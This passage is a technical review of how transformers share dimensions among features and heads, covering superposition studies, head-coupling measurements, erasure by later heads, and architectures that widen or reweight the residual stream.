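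A recent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), confirmed the broad pattern. With as many dimensions as features, every feature got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.3. In one setting, the network reconstructed its inputs well by overlapping many features at once, instead of using dedicated dimensions or opposite pairs, and the features' vectors were longer than usual. The division into dedicated, shared and dropped features is therefore clear, but the list of ways features can share dimensions is incomplete.

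### Correlated features cluster

Among these experiments, only some by Elhage and colleagues used features that were not independent. When features always appeared together, the networks made them perpendicular if there was room, placed them side by side if there was less, and merged them into one direction representing the group if there was less still. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions.

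Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the same kind of network on correlations from real text. Each of their 10,000 features records whether a common word appears in a passage from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as those for sports or people's names, clustered together. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

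Clustering can help because interference between correlated features can be useful. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network gives both the same direction with length 1/√2. A matched read of the first feature returns half its own value plus half the second's. The second half is interference, but the total is correct because the two values are equal. Each feature has a capacity of ½, the same as in an opposite pair, so you can't tell from feature capacity whether an overlap is helpful or harmful.

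Weight decay favours the best linear solution, which reconstructs the strongest shared patterns in the data, because its weights are smaller. The squared entries of W add up to only d in this solution, but to about n if every feature has a direction of length about 1 and a ReLU filters out the interference. The linear solution's directions form a tight frame even if many of them are clustered, so finding that directions are evenly spread overall doesn't show that individual features are well separated.

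The word "Beatles" shows how the two mechanisms can work together. The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, related words, such as the band members' names, strengthened its reading, and in 81% of passages containing "Beatles" the network reconstructed it better than from the word alone. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

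Prieto and colleagues tested how many words could be recovered from a network with 800 dimensions, counting a word as recovered if a reader explained at least half its variance. A linear reader recovered the 522 most frequent words, a nonlinear reader recovered another 4,073, and neither recovered the remaining words, about 5,400. Frequent words were therefore easier to recover, as the allocation rule suggests, but a word doesn't need its own dimension for a linear reader to recover it. For example, a linear reader explained 98% of the variance of the month names, although none of their directions was perpendicular to the others.

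These networks store words but do not compute anything with them. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had already seen, which is much like the original task.

### Sharing when there is room

Features can overlap even when a network has enough dimensions to separate them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can attach several features to the same neuron, and training with noise or with a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there. This is called incidental polysemanticity, because neurons respond to several features without a shortage of neurons forcing them to.

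The replication described above found no sharing when there were as many dimensions as features, so whether incidental sharing occurs depends on how the network is trained. The evidence also concerns neurons, which have fixed axes. A neuron can respond to two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other if both lie at an angle to its axis. Researchers therefore need to measure the overlaps between feature directions in the residual stream before drawing conclusions about crowding there.

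### Counting effective features

Feature capacity requires knowing the directions of all the features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates crowding without them. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculates each recovered feature's share $q_i$ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i .$$

If 100 features are equally active, F is 100. If three features have shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, F is 2.8. The paper takes F as the width the layer would need to avoid interference, and divides F by the layer's actual width to get the layer's degree of superposition.

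F is more useful as an index of how evenly activity is spread over features than as an exact count of the dimensions they need. Three features that can vary independently need three perpendicular directions to avoid all overlap, however unequal their shares of the activity. The paper itself recommends comparing values of F instead of treating them as exact counts. The index works well in toy models. Across 100 networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, the estimate from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the true weights.

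The experiments broadly support the link between sparsity and sharing. One tested transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are active on most inputs. The reversal network used about 12 effective features. When the researchers compressed it below 12 dimensions, its performance collapsed and F did not rise above the number of dimensions. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* reports a similar limit in networks that learn logical formulas, which share neurons successfully until the formulas are too large for the overlapping codes to fit, at which point accuracy breaks down.

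F also changes during training. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply just as the network stopped relying on memorised answers and began to solve new examples. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half, with the largest reductions in narrow networks. The paper suggests that under dropout each feature needs backup copies on several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features.

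Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause errors, produced more surprising results. In image classifiers, it as much as doubled F on tasks with two classes and cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Elhage and colleagues had found that toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks when superposition formed, which suggests that making a network robust should reduce superposition. The results in image classifiers show that robustness does not always require less superposition, and a network with spare room may become robust by adding features.

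The paper also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. For one early MLP layer, the paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features, roughly ten to twenty times the layer's width. These counts depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In a separate test on a small network, the count F levelled off as the autoencoder grew, provided the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer parts.

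## How do heads and neurons divide the stream in trained language models?

Wang used the weights of seven language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to compare each component's write directions with the read directions of every component it could feed. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs of components. The resulting communication map shows that training moves most pairs of heads away from a random arrangement. Some heads write strongly into the directions that later heads read, and others write into those directions less than expected by chance.

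### Measuring a connection between two heads

A head's output can affect a later head by three routes. It can change the later head's queries or its keys, which together determine how much attention each position gets, or it can change the values, which are the vectors that the head copies from one position to another. For each route, Wang computes the coupling coefficient C. Broken down into individual directions, its square is

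$$C^2=\sum_{k,l} p_k\,q_l\cos^2\theta_{kl}.$$

Here $q_l$ is the share of the writer's squared weight along its l-th output direction, $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight along its k-th input direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two. The shares on each side add to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. Each squared cosine averages 1/d for random orientations, which makes 1/d the chance level of C².

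Wang also calculated how much C² varies by chance, which gives every pair a z-score, the number of standard deviations between its C² and the chance level. Pairs at 2 or above are super-coupled, and pairs at −2 or below are avoidant. In a GPT-2 model with random weights, about 2% of pairs fall in each group. Trained models look very different:

| Model | Key route: super-coupled / avoidant | Query route | Value route |
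|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three routes, 70% to 89% of each model's head pairs fall outside the chance range. Super-coupling is more common on the key and query routes, and avoidance is more common on the value route in every model.

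Most of these departures from chance are statistically clear but moderate in size. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, completely perpendicular subspaces would have a z-score of −36, so a standard deviation is about 3% of the chance level. The median avoidant pair on the value route has a z-score of −10. If its chance variation is similar, its C² is about 28% below the chance level, so avoidant heads still overlap considerably.

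The pattern depends on depth. In GPT-2 small, which has layers 0 to 11, super-coupled pairs are concentrated among heads in layers 2 to 6 that write to the next one to three layers. Avoidant pairs are concentrated among heads in layers 7 to 11. Heads in layer 0 avoid those in layers 1 to 7 but couple strongly to the last two layers and to the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into predictions.

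Wang could see when the pattern forms in Pythia, a family of open models, because its developers published copies saved during training. In Pythia-160m, 61% of pairs on the key route and 73% on the query route were already super-coupled after 1,000 training steps, and none were avoidant. On the value route, the avoidant share rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. Pythia-2.8B developed avoidance later. At step 1,000, 56% of its value-route pairs were super-coupled and none were avoidant. The avoidant share was 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end.

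### Does avoidance limit interference?

By analogy with the interference channel, we would expect heads and neurons to avoid writing in directions read by components their output isn't meant for. This should matter most for values, because nothing filters out interference before the head copies it to other positions. For keys and queries, the softmax that produces the attention weights tends to suppress small errors.

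Wang leaves the cause of avoidance open, and some of it would occur even if interference did no harm. Suppose the read directions of all later heads together cover the stream evenly. Then the average of C² over those readers is exactly 1/d for any writer, so a head that couples strongly to a few readers must fall below chance with others. This balance could partly explain the value route, where a quarter of the pairs are far above chance and most of the rest are moderately below. Computing the mean of C² over all value-route pairs would help test this. If the mean is well below 1/d, the balance alone cannot explain the avoidance.

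A division of labour between layers could also produce avoidance. To affect the prediction, the last layers have to write along directions that the unembedding matrix reads. If heads read mostly from other directions, the late heads will avoid one another simply because their output is directed at the unembedding matrix rather than at other heads.

Neurons show little sign of avoiding one another. A single pair cannot count as avoidant, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and even a cosine of exactly zero has a z-score of only −0.7. But if neurons generally avoided one another, the cosines between their write and read directions would cluster more tightly around zero than those between random directions. Wang found that the spread of these cosines was within 3% of the random value.

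Avoidance also becomes less common in deeper GPT-2 models, falling on the value route from 65% of pairs in the 12-layer model to 51% in the 36-layer one. If crowding were the main cause, avoidance should become more common with depth. The heads in each layer together have as many output dimensions as the stream, so 36 layers have three times as many head output dimensions per stream dimension as 12 layers. The comparison is rough because the larger model is also wider.

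The census therefore gives only weak support to the interference explanation. Training produces avoidance, which is strongest where interference should do the most harm, but the same pattern could arise from selective coupling and from late heads writing for the output.

### From possible channels to actual use

The map shows which channels the weights allow, but not what passes through them. Two strongly coupled heads might never be active on the same text. Because the coefficient averages over all directions, an avoidant pair could still exchange an important signal along a single shared direction.

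Neurons give some evidence that strong couplings carry signals. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 of 623 million candidate neuron pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 between one neuron's write direction and the other's read direction, while random directions would produce essentially none. On ordinary text, the activity of these pairs has a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Such strong couplings are even rarer in Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,837 among 133 billion candidate pairs.

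Wang studied heads with an ablation experiment, which disables components and measures what the model can no longer do. Wang first kept only the 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 head-to-head connections that were exceptionally strong for their route and distance. A standard network-clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy earlier text by helping the model predict B after A if B followed A before.

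Each test prompt was a string of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that can copy from its context has a much lower loss on the repeat than on the first string. Wang replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts, so the head still wrote to the stream but its output no longer depended on the prompt.

| Heads disabled in GPT-2 small | Share of copying advantage lost | Median for matched random heads |
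|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The other 25 heads in the community | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The first two losses add up to more than 100%, so the two groups do not contribute independently. In GPT-2 medium, disabling the five main induction heads removed only 4.7% of the advantage, while disabling the whole community removed 93.4%.

The results are less clear in some other models. In GPT-Neo, disabling random heads from the same layers did almost as much damage as disabling the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched controls had to include half of the community's heads. Disabling those controls removed 90.5% of the advantage. Disabling random heads from outside the community removed only 2.9%, but those heads were not matched by layer.

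Copying depends mostly on heads, but neurons that couple to the induction heads also contribute. Disabling the 1,000 neurons with the strongest combined coupling to these heads removed 19.5% of GPT-2 small's copying advantage, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Wang also found that deleting two directions from the whole stream removes most of the copying ability in six models. Strong couplings in the weights can therefore identify components that a model uses together, at least for copying. These experiments did not test whether avoidant pairs protect each other from interference.

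### Narrow channels between heads

The ranking of individual connections depends on the measure. The coupling coefficient gives more weight to directions that a head uses strongly. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares heads with a measure that counts every dimension of a head's subspace equally. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, and the total can be interpreted as the number of dimensions they share. By the paper's formula, two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream share about 5.3 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

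Over all pairs of heads, this measure and the coupling coefficient agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations dropped to between −0.25 and 0.19. The overall pattern in Wang's census is therefore more reliable than its list of the strongest connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found that overlaps on the value route differ clearly from those of random subspaces, but their measure of the difference is unsigned, so it does not confirm that the overlaps are smaller than chance.

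Both measures can miss a narrow channel. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied heads in GPT-2 small whose interactions were known from earlier research. Given a sentence that mentions John and Mary and then continues "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Inhibition heads respond to the repeated name and make a later "mover" head pay less attention to it, so that the mover head copies the other name. The coupling coefficients for whole heads were not reliably higher for pairs known to interact than for random pairs.

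Even a perfect one-dimensional channel between two heads would not stand out in C². Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally, share exactly one of them and are otherwise randomly oriented. Their C² is only about 16% above chance, a z-score of roughly 8, which is half the median for super-coupled pairs on GPT-2 small's key route.

Merullo and colleagues solved this by splitting each head's matrices into 64 components, each with a single input direction and a single output direction. In one inhibition head, one component's coupling to the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Deleting the most strongly coupled component from an inhibition head usually weakened the inhibition effect by 7% to 14%. They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a point along that component's output direction. Moving the point from one end to the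 other changed whether the mover head ignored the first or the second name, whatever the names were.

The heads used one dimension to signal a position in a list. A connection on the value route used two dimensions. The method found no similarly narrow channel on the key route.

### A channel that runs out of room

Merullo and colleagues then tested the inhibition channel with longer lists. Each prompt named N objects and then repeated all but one in a different order, and the model had to name the missing one. GPT-2 small got worse as N grew from 3 to 20.

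One dimension was not enough to select among more than two objects. With three components from the inhibition heads, the researchers could direct the mover head's attention to any object in a short list. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to fragment at around 9 or 10 objects.

Setting the three components to a point suited to the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, close to the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The intervention used the position of the correct answer, so it shows what the channel could carry if the model wrote the right signal to it.

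With short lists, the earlier heads therefore use the channel poorly even though it has enough room, while long lists overcrowd the channel itself. The channel uses only 3 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so it can run out of bandwidth while many other dimensions are free, much as a CDMA sender with one signature cannot use the rest of the signal space.

### How many dimensions attention uses

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the stream whole attention blocks write to. They collected 10 million output vectors from each part of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and computed the effective rank, which applies the exponential-of-entropy formula for effective features to the amount of variation along perpendicular axes.

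| Vectors measured | Effective rank, as a share of d | Share of dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | About 60% | 39.1% |
| MLP outputs | About 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | About 90% | 96.9% |

The last column shows how many dimensions the researchers had to keep to undo 99% of the damage caused by deleting the vectors entirely. They found the same contrast in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 models.

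The stream is wide enough for the heads in one layer to write to separate subspaces. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, and 32 × 128 equals the stream's width of 4,096. But Wang, Ge and colleagues traced the low rank largely to the matrix that maps the heads' results back into the stream, and suggest that the heads' output subspaces overlap. Some heads also make little use of part of their own space. In the final layer of the models studied in *ReasonCACHE* (2026), most heads had 90% of the variance of their values in fewer than half of the available dimensions. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a similar concentration in the queries, keys and values of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

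These results are consistent with the prediction that the stream's energy should be spread evenly, because that prediction concerns all writers together, and MLP outputs use many directions that attention outputs do not. But an effective rank of 90% is only weak evidence for an even spread, because the measure gives considerable weight to directions with little variance. If half of a stream's dimensions carried only 1% of its variance, its effective rank would still be 68% of the width.

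The loss measurements, in which Llama-3.1-8B needed nearly all its dimensions, are harder to reconcile with Oskin's finding that a model with the GPT-2 small architecture uses about a quarter of its stream. The models and methods differ, and the result also depends on which vectors one compares. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measured how the vectors at different positions in a single multiple-choice prompt vary. In all 14 models, the effective rank of this variation was lowest in the middle layers and rose again towards the last layers. A stream that appears to use nearly all its dimensions across millions of tokens can therefore vary along far fewer within one prompt.

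Overlapping heads interfere only if they send different messages. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts with separate roles. One pair of these parts makes several heads in the same layer attend to the preceding token. The subspaces these heads read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and those they wrote to overlapped about as much or slightly more.

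Bushnaq and colleagues found these effects in one layer of a small model and call them "very weak". If the pattern is real, the heads read different information about the preceding token and write it to partly shared directions. Some of this overlap could be useful, since several heads can build up one feature by writing in the same direction. A low effective rank does not show whether the overlap is useful or causes interference.

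### Erasing earlier writes

A model can also free space in the stream by removing a message after later components have read it. Elhage and colleagues (2021) suggested that some components do this and called it memory management. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer with a stream of width 512.

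The ratio $x\cdot b/\|b\|^2$ measures how much of a head's write $b$ remains in the stream $x$. It is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1 and dropped to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the original write.

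The six heads were responding to the earlier write. Janiak and colleagues subtracted that write from the vectors the six heads use to compute their values, but left it in the stream. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the layer's erasure depends on this connection.

It is less clear that the erasure serves to free bandwidth, because nobody showed that other components then used the cleared directions. Layer 2 may also be removing a fixed offset as well as information about the text. The researchers tested four next-token predictions for which the early head seemed to favour the correct token, such as "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. When they fed the head unrelated text, it appeared to favour the same token by the same amount.

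Erasure can mislead researchers who judge a component only by what it writes. Direct logit attribution, a common method, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate which tokens the component makes more likely. In gelu-4l, the layer 2 heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

Some heads counteract a prediction instead of erasing a particular head's output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. When earlier components make a word from the context a likely next token, this head attends to that word and lowers its probability. This description fit 80% of sampled cases in which the head helped the model most. In one setting, copy suppression also explained 39% of self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. For example, if researchers disable a head that copies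 a word, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the prediction changes less than expected.

These studies concern heads, but a single neuron could also erase a signal. If a ReLU neuron reads along a unit direction r and writes along −r, it removes any positive component along r and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

Erasure differs from dirty-paper coding, where the sender adapts to known interference because cancelling it would take too much power. In a transformer, normalisation applies to the sum in the stream, so a write that cancels another makes that sum smaller. Erasing a write that held a fifth of the stream's energy makes every signal perpendicular to it about 12% larger in the normalised copy.

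Subtraction also needs no code shared between writer and reader, and it helps every later component. It is closer to successive cancellation, except that a radio receiver subtracts a decoded signal from its own copy, while a head subtracts it from the stream that all later components read. Subtraction is therefore useful only after the components that need the message have read it.

### Writing to a growing stream

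If components add more than they erase, the stream vector gets longer. For perpendicular writes, the squared lengths add, so 16 writes of equal size produce a vector four times as long as one of them. Trained transformers usually have longer stream vectors in later layers, so normalisation reduces the effect of a write of a given size there.

If the stream's length grows by 5% per layer, an early write that no later component has changed shrinks to about half its original size in the normalised copy after 14 layers. At that growth rate, a write in the last layer of a 48-layer model must be about ten times as large as one in the first layer to change the normalised vector by the same amount.

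Growth weakens old messages without any component erasing them, but unlike the erasing heads in gelu-4l, it is not selective. A signal that has to reach the last layer fades at the same rate as one that no later component reads, unless some component amplifies it.

The communication map does not include this effect, because the coupling coefficient divides out the size of both matrices. The map may therefore overstate how strongly early heads can influence late ones. Wang found that the share of head pairs with a selected connection rises from about 6% for adjacent layers to about 12% for layers seven or more apart. Over such distances, even a well-aligned write could be weak by the time the later head reads it.

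## Does a wider stream make a better model?

If interference limits a transformer, a wider stream should lower its loss even with the same amount of computation. Since 2025, several groups have widened the stream with almost no extra computation, which lowered the loss, though each further doubling tends to help less. Other designs keep the width fixed and change only how layers weight earlier outputs, and they lower the loss by about as much or more. The gains from widening are therefore only moderate evidence that interference was the limit.

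### A loss proportional to 1/d

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference explains much of this curve. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They adjusted a training penalty on the weights to make a network store either all the features or only the most frequent ones.

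For a network that stores every feature, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose only feature j is active, with value v. A matched read of an inactive feature i returns $v\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$ instead of zero, a squared error of $v^2(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$.
2. When n is much larger than d, the Welch bound keeps the average squared overlap from falling below about 1/d.
3. Adding up the errors for all the inactive features gives
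$$\sum_{i\neq j} v^2 (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \approx \frac{n}{d}\,v^2,$$
which is proportional to 1/d for a fixed set of features.
4. A ReLU with a negative offset blocks much of this interference but also shrinks the true signal. The best offset is about as large as a typical overlap, 1/√d, so the squared errors that remain still scale as 1/d.

In the toy networks, the loss fell as d to a power between −0.89 and −1.01 for three distributions of feature frequency. It also grew in proportion to the average number of active features, which the researchers varied from 1 to about 7. Both results match the k/d formula for interference in a matched read.

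Networks that stored only frequent features gained less from width, because their loss came from the features they dropped. If the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, doubling the width should remove about 13% of that loss instead of half.

Liu and colleagues then evaluated four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The models' losses fit a constant plus a term proportional to $d^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88 from published fits. In the four open families, the average squared overlap between output directions, one for each vocabulary token, also fell roughly as 1/d.

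These fits don't establish that interference limits the loss. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so the overlaps would look much the same even if they didn't limit the loss. Width also wasn't the only thing that changed between models. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about $d^{2.52}$, so any power law in the number of parameters is also a power law in width. The paper acknowledges that deeper models may separately improve by processing text better, and that nobody knows how that part of the loss scales. It also cites a rival theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/width because many parameters do the same task and their independent errors average out.

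### Widening the stream alone

A better test widens the stream alone, as the matrix-valued stream X of *Residual Matrix Transformers* allows. In an ordinary transformer with the shape of GPT-2 medium, doubling the width would also double the number of parameters and raise the computation per example by about 94%. In the matrix design, an attention head multiplies its output $o$, which has 64 entries, by a learned key vector $w$ and adds the resulting matrix to X. A later head reads with its own key $r$:

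$$r\cdot X=\sum_j (r\cdot w_j)\,o_j .$$

This is the earlier formula for signal and interference, with the keys as signatures and whole vectors as the messages. Widening the stream lengthens the keys but not the messages, so it adds less than 1% to the parameters and computation.

The largest model had 305 million parameters and a stream four times as wide as that of a 405-million-parameter transformer. It reached the transformer's final training loss of 3.03 with 41% fewer training tokens and 58% fewer arithmetic operations. Only part of this reduction in operations comes from width. The model needs about 28% fewer operations per token because short keys replace the large matrices in its attention heads, which would also apply with a narrow stream. It also ran slowly on existing software and took 4% longer than the transformer to reach the same loss.

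One ablation isolates the effect of width much better. The researchers trained six models the size of GPT-2 small with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers, and the loss fell with every increase in width. The widest model needed 25% fewer tokens than the 768-number model to reach the same loss. At 768 numbers, the matrix design had a training loss of 3.42 and an ordinary GPT-2 had 3.43, so the matrix design itself made almost no difference.

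This is the clearest support for the prediction, but it has another possible explanation. Longer keys also change how much signals and gradients grow or shrink as they pass through the network at the start of training. According to the paper's calculations, its design preserves their size better than a transformer does in every operation except attention's writes. The design could have an advantage of this kind at 4,096 numbers even though it matched GPT-2 at 768. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the interference in the readings, as well as the loss, at each width.

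*Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from ByteDance, tested wider streams at a larger scale. Each layer compresses the wide stream to the original width, does its usual computation and spreads the result back over the wide stream. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 0.8 billion. After 500 billion training tokens, the wider streams had reduced the loss as follows:

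| Width of the stream | Measured reduction in loss | Reduction if the gain follows 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.020 | 0.020 (fitted) |
| 4 times | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| 8 times | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The last column shows the values predicted if one part of the loss is proportional to 1/d, with the size of that part set from the first row. The predictions are close to the other two measurements. If this assumption holds, even unlimited width would reduce the loss by only about 0.04 from a baseline of roughly 1.63.

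The paper instead fits a constant gain of 0.0069 per doubling to the three widened models. Extended back to the original width, that line misses the baseline by about 0.014. Either the returns to width fall faster than the line implies, or the new connections give a one-time benefit unrelated to width. Three widths are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Another ablation held the width fixed and divided the stream into more pieces that layers can route separately. Going from two pieces to four helped slightly at double width. At four and eight times the width, finer division made little difference, so the gains in the table probably do not come from finer routing. The gains may still come from better access to earlier layers. The paper describes the wide stream as a memory that, at eight times the width, has room for 64 layer outputs, each compressed to an eighth of its size.

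A larger model, with 3.3 billion active parameters, reached the baseline's loss with 2.5 times fewer tokens when its residual stream was eight times as wide. The difference in loss was only about 0.03, but late in training even a small improvement takes many tokens.

Both designs can reduce interference between layers, but neither tests the overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured. Both return to the original width before computing the model's output, so the output directions are as crowded as before.

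### Several parallel streams

Hyper-Connections, a design from 2024, keeps several streams of width d side by side, usually four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, developed a more stable version at the AI company DeepSeek. If the rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams before layer ℓ, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's ordinary computation, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1}=A_\ell X_\ell + b_\ell\,F_\ell(a_\ell\cdot X_\ell).$$

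The weights $a_\ell$ set how much the layer reads from each stream, the weights $b_\ell$ set how much it writes to each, and the small matrix $A_\ell$ mixes the streams.

Xie and colleagues tested the three parts by first fixing all of them, then letting the model learn them one at a time. When all three are fixed, each layer reads the average of the streams and adds its output to every stream. That average behaves like an ordinary residual stream, so the extra streams are useless. Learned mixing lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned reading weights brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing weights brought it to 0.027.

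The 0.022 gain must have come from weighting earlier outputs differently, not from added bandwidth. In that run, every layer still read only the average of the streams, and mixing could change this average only by giving earlier outputs different weights.

Unrestricted mixing also made large models unstable, because the matrices $A_\ell$ multiply across layers. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the combined mixing amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped after around 12,000 training steps. DeepSeek's version requires the entries of each $A_\ell$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to add up to 1, which reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6 times. Such a matrix leaves the average of the streams unchanged, so mixing can help only if layers also read from or write to the streams unequally.

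The stable version took 6.7% longer to train than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model and finished with a loss 0.021 lower. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model. It also beat the unrestricted version on seven of eight benchmarks. Both of those versions had four streams, so stability affects the results even when the width is the same. DeepSeek has since used the stable version in a released series of models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

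### Choosing among earlier outputs

An ordinary stream gives every output the same weight, so each one fades as the stream grows. The team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Their alternative, Attention Residuals, stores the earlier outputs separately and lets each attention or MLP block choose how to combine them. If $o_0$ is the token's embedding and $o_i$ the output of block i, then block ℓ receives

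$$x_\ell=\sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{\ell,i}\,o_i,\qquad \alpha_{\ell,i}=\frac{\exp\big(q_\ell\cdot \mathrm{norm}(o_i)\big)}{\sum_{j<\ell}\exp\big(q_\ell\cdot \mathrm{norm}(o_j)\big)}.$$

The model learns one vector $q_\ell$ for each block, and "norm" rescales each output to a standard length. The input $x_\ell$ has the same width as before.

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) compares this design with an ordinary transformer and with four unrestricted parallel streams, all trained on the same data and schedule. The paper's own variant splits the vector into several parts and computes separate weights for each part, without adding parameters.

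| Parameters | Ordinary stream | Four parallel streams | Attention Residuals | Multi-head version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.031 | 2.999 | 2.970 | 2.969 |
| 350 million | 2.997 | 2.931 | 2.876 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.894 | 2.807 | 2.759 | 2.754 |

At every size, better weighting at the original width improved the model more than four parallel streams did. The table also shows that a model's size is a poor guide to the width of its stream. Between 350 million and 1 billion parameters, the ordinary transformer's loss fell by 0.10, but its stream became only 25% wider, while its number of layers grew by 50%.

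The results come from one random seed and depend on the data. In an earlier replication on web text, the single-head version did worse than the ordinary transformer at 1 billion parameters, possibly because the vectors $q_\ell$ started from random values instead of zero. The number of parts also matters, since splitting the vector into 16 lost half of the gain at that size.

Luo and colleagues also added multi-head weighting to an existing model with 8 billion parameters. They used the variant in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) so that the conversion did not change the model's behaviour at first. After further training, the converted model scored 3.2 percentage points higher on GSM8K than a control with the same training schedule. Selective weighting can therefore help even when a model was first trained with an ordinary stream.

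Reduced interference could still explain these gains. The 1-billion-parameter model keeps up to 73 vectors separate, which resembles giving every sender its own time slot. When a layer puts a low weight on outputs it does not need, it also reduces their interference.

*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports experiments that bear on this explanation. To save memory, a model can add up the outputs within groups of blocks and choose only among the sums. Su trained models with 500 million parameters and 48 blocks. The ordinary version had a loss of 2.997. Keeping all the outputs separate lowered the loss to 2.972, keeping 16 sums lowered it to 2.964, and keeping 8 sums lowered it to 2.973. If interference between the outputs were the main problem, keeping them all separate should have helped the most, but keeping 16 sums helped more. However, choosing among more vectors may also be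 harder to learn.

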